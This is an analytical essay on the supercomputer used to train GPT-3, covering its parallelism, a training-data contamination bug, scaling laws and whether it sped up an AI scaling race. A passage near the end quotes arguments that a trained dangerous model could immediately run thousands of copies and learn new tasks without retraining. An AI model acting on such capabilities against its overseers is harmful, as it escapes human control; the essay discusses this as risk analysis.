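OpenAI did not publish how it divided GPT-3 among GPUs, but a single copy of the model might have occupied 64. NVIDIA used that layout in its A100 test, with eight GPUs per layer and eight pipeline stages. To use thousands of GPUs, OpenAI also needed data parallelism, in which many copies of the model average their gradients before each update.

Averaging gradients across copies of the model creates the heaviest traffic between servers. With 64 GPUs per copy, each server holds an eighth of the model, so it has 44 gigabytes of gradients to average. It sends roughly twice that amount, first to add up the gradients and then to share the result. This takes about 1.75 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 7 seconds at the 100 gigabits per second that other Azure customers had.

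GPT-3 needed roughly 94,000 updates, each based on 3.2 million tokens. If 10,000 GPUs finished in 14.8 days, one update took just under 14 seconds. Sending gradients over the slower network could have taken half of that time, although software can hide some of the delay by sending them while the GPUs are still calculating. The faster network was therefore very useful for a run of this size.

Adding more copies also makes the bubbles worse. A batch of 3.2 million tokens contains about 1,560 passages. 10,000 GPUs would hold 156 copies, each with only ten passages to process. In a simple eight-stage pipeline that handles one passage at a time, ten passages take 17 steps, so each stage would be idle 41% of the time. With 2,500 GPUs, each copy would get 40 passages and the idle share would fall to 15%. OpenAI may have used a different layout, but this is another reason to doubt that it used the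 whole machine for one run.

In OpenAI's largest jobs, if any one part failed, the whole job stopped. The software regularly saved the state of the training run as a checkpoint and resumed from the latest one after a failure. OpenAI tested GPUs when a server started up and at intervals afterwards, and automatically took faulty servers out of use. It also reported that its clusters had "full bisection bandwidth", which means that one half of the machine can communicate with the other half at full speed. A job could therefore run on any free servers, regardless of location.

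### The mistake OpenAI did not fix

Brown and colleagues tried to remove any text from GPT-3's training data that shared a run of 13 words with the tests they planned to use, because a language model that has already seen a test's questions may answer them from memory. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and they wrote that the cost of training made it infeasible to train the model again.

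OpenAI scored GPT-3 again on only the test questions that did not overlap with its training data, to estimate how much the overlap had inflated its scores. Most results barely changed. OpenAI marked two results with an asterisk as possibly inflated and left out several tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* cites estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $12 million, or 1.2% of Microsoft's investment. A second run would have needed another 148,000 GPU-days, about 4% of what 10,000 GPUs can supply in a year. OpenAI did not think it could afford a second run, even though it had one of the largest AI machines in the world to itself.

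OpenAI's decision not to repeat the training run is only moderate evidence that computing was scarce, because a second run would have produced cleaner test scores but probably not a noticeably better model. Still, a laboratory with thousands of idle GPUs would have had little reason not to repeat it, so OpenAI presumably had other work waiting for them.

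## Whether the machine sped up the race to build larger models

In a scaling race, AI developers compete to train ever larger models, and each builds a bigger machine partly because a rival has built one or seems about to. Computing can also grow without a race, because a laboratory that ignores its rivals will still buy more chips as they get faster and cheaper.

OpenAI's supercomputer was partly a product of such rivalry, since Microsoft invested in OpenAI largely out of fear of Google. The argument that the machine then sped up the race, and did harm by doing so, has four premises:

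1. The machine let OpenAI do a training run that it could not have done otherwise.
2. That run, GPT-3, showed that making models larger pays.
3. Other developers responded by building larger machines.
4. Faster scaling made AI less safe.

### Whether OpenAI needed the machine

Google had already completed a training run of comparable size with far fewer chips. In December 2019 it trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, using 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, or 36% of GPT-3's total. According to Patterson and colleagues, this took 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips 30 days, at an average of 42.3 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that speed the same chips could have done GPT-3's arithmetic in 84 days. GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters as Meena, so splitting it across the chips might have slowed them somewhat.

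OpenAI might have rented such chips, since Google offered them through its cloud and had hosted OpenAI's Dota 2 project. The government's Summit supercomputer also had nearly three times as many V100s as OpenAI's machine. Training GPT-3, at 148,000 GPU-days, would have occupied all of Summit for a little over five days. But OpenAI could hardly have relied on a shared government machine to run experiments all year.

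Even Azure's ordinary service might have been enough. With its limit of 800 V100s, the run would have taken about 185 days at the speed OpenAI measured. The slower network would have added little time, because with so few GPUs each update takes almost three minutes, and only about seven seconds of that is spent exchanging gradients.

These sums cover only the final run. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 and had other research to do. Few laboratories could get 10,000 connected GPUs and the engineers to keep them working, and Microsoft had refused a similar request in 2017. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs, not counting preliminary experiments. A laboratory with only enough hardware for the final run would have had unusually little.

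So the first premise is too strong. The machine probably let OpenAI train GPT-3 months earlier than it could have elsewhere, and run more experiments first.

### What GPT-3 showed about scale

OpenAI had a forecast of what a larger model would achieve. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues) reported how a model's loss falls as its developers add parameters, data or compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

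Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its width or depth, mattered very little within a wide range.

GPT-3 tested whether the trend would continue. Brown and colleagues extended it by another two orders of magnitude of compute and saw only small deviations from the predicted curve, which is roughly:

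loss ≈ 2.57 ÷ C^0.048, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days

Under the formula, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.3%, and multiplying it by 100 lowers the loss by 20%. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the predicted loss is 1.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of 17.7% for the correct next token. With a hundredth of the compute, that probability would be 11.5%.

Even when a hundredfold increase in spending improves prediction only slightly, it can bring large gains on particular tasks. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% after seeing a few worked examples in its input, with no further training. The previous best score was 68.0%, by Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing model. Before GPT-3, other researchers had concluded from the small gains on this test that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was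 "not the path forward".

Size accounts for only part of that improvement. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without the worked examples, and a version with just 2.7 billion parameters beat the Turing model when given them. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, compared with 68.0% for a system that was trained specifically for such questions and could look things up. On Natural Questions, a similar test, GPT-3 scored 29.9% and the same system scored 44.5%. GPT-3 also did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

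The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper met "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that the consensus was disappointment at moderate gains from a huge model. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay, Gwern disagreed, noting that the vast increase in size had not run into the diminishing returns that many people expected, since each further doubling still brought roughly the percentage improvement that the power law predicted.

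Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they recommended increasing model size in proportion to C^0.73 and data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only about 1.9 times as much text.

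Google had used about 1,300 petaflop/s-days to train Meena, some 26 times what OpenAI used for a version of GPT-3 of about the same size. Under Kaplan and colleagues' recipe, Google could have trained a far larger model with the same compute. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, later found that the recipe gave too little weight to data, and its 2022 model Chinchilla beat GPT-3 with fewer parameters and much more text. But in 2020 OpenAI's advantage over Google seems to have come more from how it planned to use compute than from how much it had.

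### How other developers responded

In July 2020, Andy Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, on a timescale of months. Jones put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and about the same on capital investment. They could easily spend $1 billion on a much larger model if their executives began to see language models as a source of profit.

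Jones listed possible obstacles, such as the supply of chips and the difficulty of connecting 500,000 V100s. Nine months later, no publicly known project had come near 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones called the original post "shrill" and wrote that convincing the people who controlled the companies' budgets was apparently much harder than expected.

In a comment under Jones's post, Gwern had offered the explanation that Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI laboratories, was too focused on short-term products, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with inspiration from the brain. In Gwern's view, neither believed in scaling the way OpenAI's leading researchers did. About two years later, Gwern wrote that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. This is the most direct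 testimony that rivals changed course after GPT-3, but Gwern was an outsider inferring the laboratories' beliefs from what they published.

A broader dataset on hardware covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. It was compiled by Pilz and colleagues, some of whom work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. They searched company announcements, the TOP500 and records of notable models, and estimate that they captured 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They fitted a trend to the 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest when they began operating.

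Performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5 times a year. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally, each by a factor of 1.6 a year. Companies' share of the total rose from 40% to 80%, and their leading systems grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for those of governments and universities. The dataset covers Google poorly, which is a serious gap for studying responses to OpenAI, but the shift towards companies is probably too large for missing systems to explain.

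Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth partly to GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. They say these products attracted investment, which paid for better machines, which led to better products and more investment. This is plausible, but the trend alone can't confirm it. Better chips and Kaplan and colleagues' published results would have encouraged developers to build larger machines anyway, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, probably did more than GPT-3 to attract investors. The data also begin in 2019, so they include very little from before GPT-3 to compare with what followed.

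Longer-term data on training runs count somewhat against the idea that GPT-3 sped up the race. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for notable models, and grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024 for the largest models. If GPT-3 had set off a much faster race, the second figure should be noticeably higher. Growth rates can't rule out the possibility that GPT-3 kept up a pace that would otherwise have slowed as costs rose.

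In any case, later machines soon dwarfed OpenAI's:

| System | Date | Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Multiple of the 2020 machine | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's machine | 2020 | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 3.6 MW |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 160 | 300 MW |
| Colossus 2 | August 2026 | about 1.1 × 10²¹ | about 900 | 946 MW |

Elon Musk's company xAI built both Colossus systems in Memphis, Tennessee. The speed given for Colossus 2 is converted from an estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) that the site has the computing power of 1,112,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Cottier and Bye called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (November 2026). The largest by electrical power, at about 1,037 megawatts, is the one Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, according to Epoch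 AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The power figures in the table are only roughly comparable. The 3.6 megawatts is the average draw while training GPT-3, assuming OpenAI used all 10,000 GPUs. The other two figures are capacities, and the Colossus 2 figure leaves out cooling.

OpenAI's own contracts have grown on a similar scale. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, reported a six-year deal with TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips. TensorWave will reserve the capacity for OpenAI, as Microsoft did in 2020, but will spread it over several sites, with the first due in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, so the TensorWave sites would draw about 75 to 100 times as much power as GPT-3's training run, and TensorWave is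 only one of OpenAI's suppliers.

Since August 2024, the record for the largest site has passed between Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found the same doubling time for all AI chips combined, so the largest sites have only kept pace with the total. Several companies expanding at that rate would often overtake each other even if none were responding to the others, so the changing record is weak evidence of a race. Executives' messages to each other are better evidence, and Microsoft's emails about Google date from before OpenAI had its machine.

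### Whether faster scaling made AI less safe

Researchers need years to learn how to control a new kind of system, and the main worry is that faster scaling gives them fewer years before the systems become dangerous. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes a July 2021 comment by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on safety at Anthropic, that "the deadline might be very early indeed". Hatfield-Dodds also thought researchers might get only "prosaic" alignment, which means making AI safe with roughly the methods developers already use to build it. Jones was worried enough after GPT-3 to change careers and work on AI safety.

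Gwern pointed to another danger in the discussion of Jones's post. Because training a neural network costs millions of times more than running it once, anyone who can afford to train a dangerous model can immediately run thousands of copies. GPT-3 used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages. At that rate, the electricity used to train it could have produced some 320 million pages. Another commenter found the high cost of training reassuring because a model could not quickly retrain itself. Gwern replied that it wouldn't need to, since a trained model can learn new tasks from a few examples.

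Commercial pressure could make both problems worse. If Pilz and colleagues are right that revenue from each product pays for the next machine, a company that delays a release for safety testing also delays the money for its next model. That is a reason to expect companies to skimp on safety testing, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so with GPT-3.

One reply is that a safety-minded laboratory should lead the race. A commenter on Jones's post described OpenAI as more altruistic than a typical AI research group, and worried that the post would encourage others to compete with OpenAI. Someone answered that GPT-3 was already encouraging them, because OpenAI had begun offering it to software developers and every technology executive could see what it did. But if rivals respond to OpenAI's success by building larger machines, as the third premise holds, OpenAI's lead won't last long enough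 to protect anyone.

GPT-3 also gave safety researchers early notice of the kind of AI they might need to study. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, shifted towards studying transformers, the type of network that GPT-3 uses, because of OpenAI's work. A commenter on Jones's post complained that much of the earlier safety research seemed to concern a hypothetical kind of AI. If so, a few years of research on systems like GPT-3 could be more useful than a longer period spent on hypothetical ones.

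A related reply concerns what Jones called an overhang, a period in which the world already has the hardware for much more powerful AI but nobody has noticed. The longer it lasts, the larger the jump when someone uses the hardware. Jones cited a commenter called orthonormal, who argued that GPT-3 at least made such a jump less likely. This argument would be strong if the stock of hardware were fixed, but it is weaker if GPT-3 also led investors to buy more chips, because GPT-3 then added to the stock of unused hardware as well as drawing on it.

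Google was already ahead in hardware, as Meena's training run suggests, so others might reply that OpenAI's restraint would have achieved nothing. But by Gwern's account, Google had no intention of using that hardware to train a giant language model. If so, OpenAI's example did make a difference.

Nobody has measured the net effect on safety, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The argument about early warning has the best support, because at least one organisation changed its research as a result. Whether that made up for the lost time depends on how much time was lost because of the machine, which is easier to estimate.

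### If Microsoft had declined

Kaplan and colleagues would probably have published their results even if Microsoft had turned OpenAI down in 2019, as it did in 2017 and as Bill Gates wanted. Their paper came out around the time the machine was ready, so they must have done most of their experiments on other hardware.

Without Microsoft, OpenAI would have needed another supplier of computing power. It could perhaps have paid the estimated $12 million for the final GPT-3 training run on rented chips, but a large research programme around it would have been much harder to fund. Finding an investor and training on fewer GPUs might have delayed GPT-3 until late 2020 or 2021.

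Without the Azure machine, Google might have reached GPT-3's scale before OpenAI. If the compute for Google's largest training run had grown from Meena's level at the usual rate of 4.2 times a year, it would have matched GPT-3's in about September 2020, less than four months after OpenAI published. But Google would also have had to use that compute on a very large model, and Gwern thought it lacked the conviction to try.

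As a rough guess, Microsoft's decision probably brought GPT-3 forward by a few months to two years, and the turn to scaling among OpenAI's rivals by no more than that. Without Microsoft, GPT-3 would have come two years later only if OpenAI had failed to find another backer. Even then, its researchers would have kept believing in scaling, and some might have taken the idea to Google, which already had the chips.
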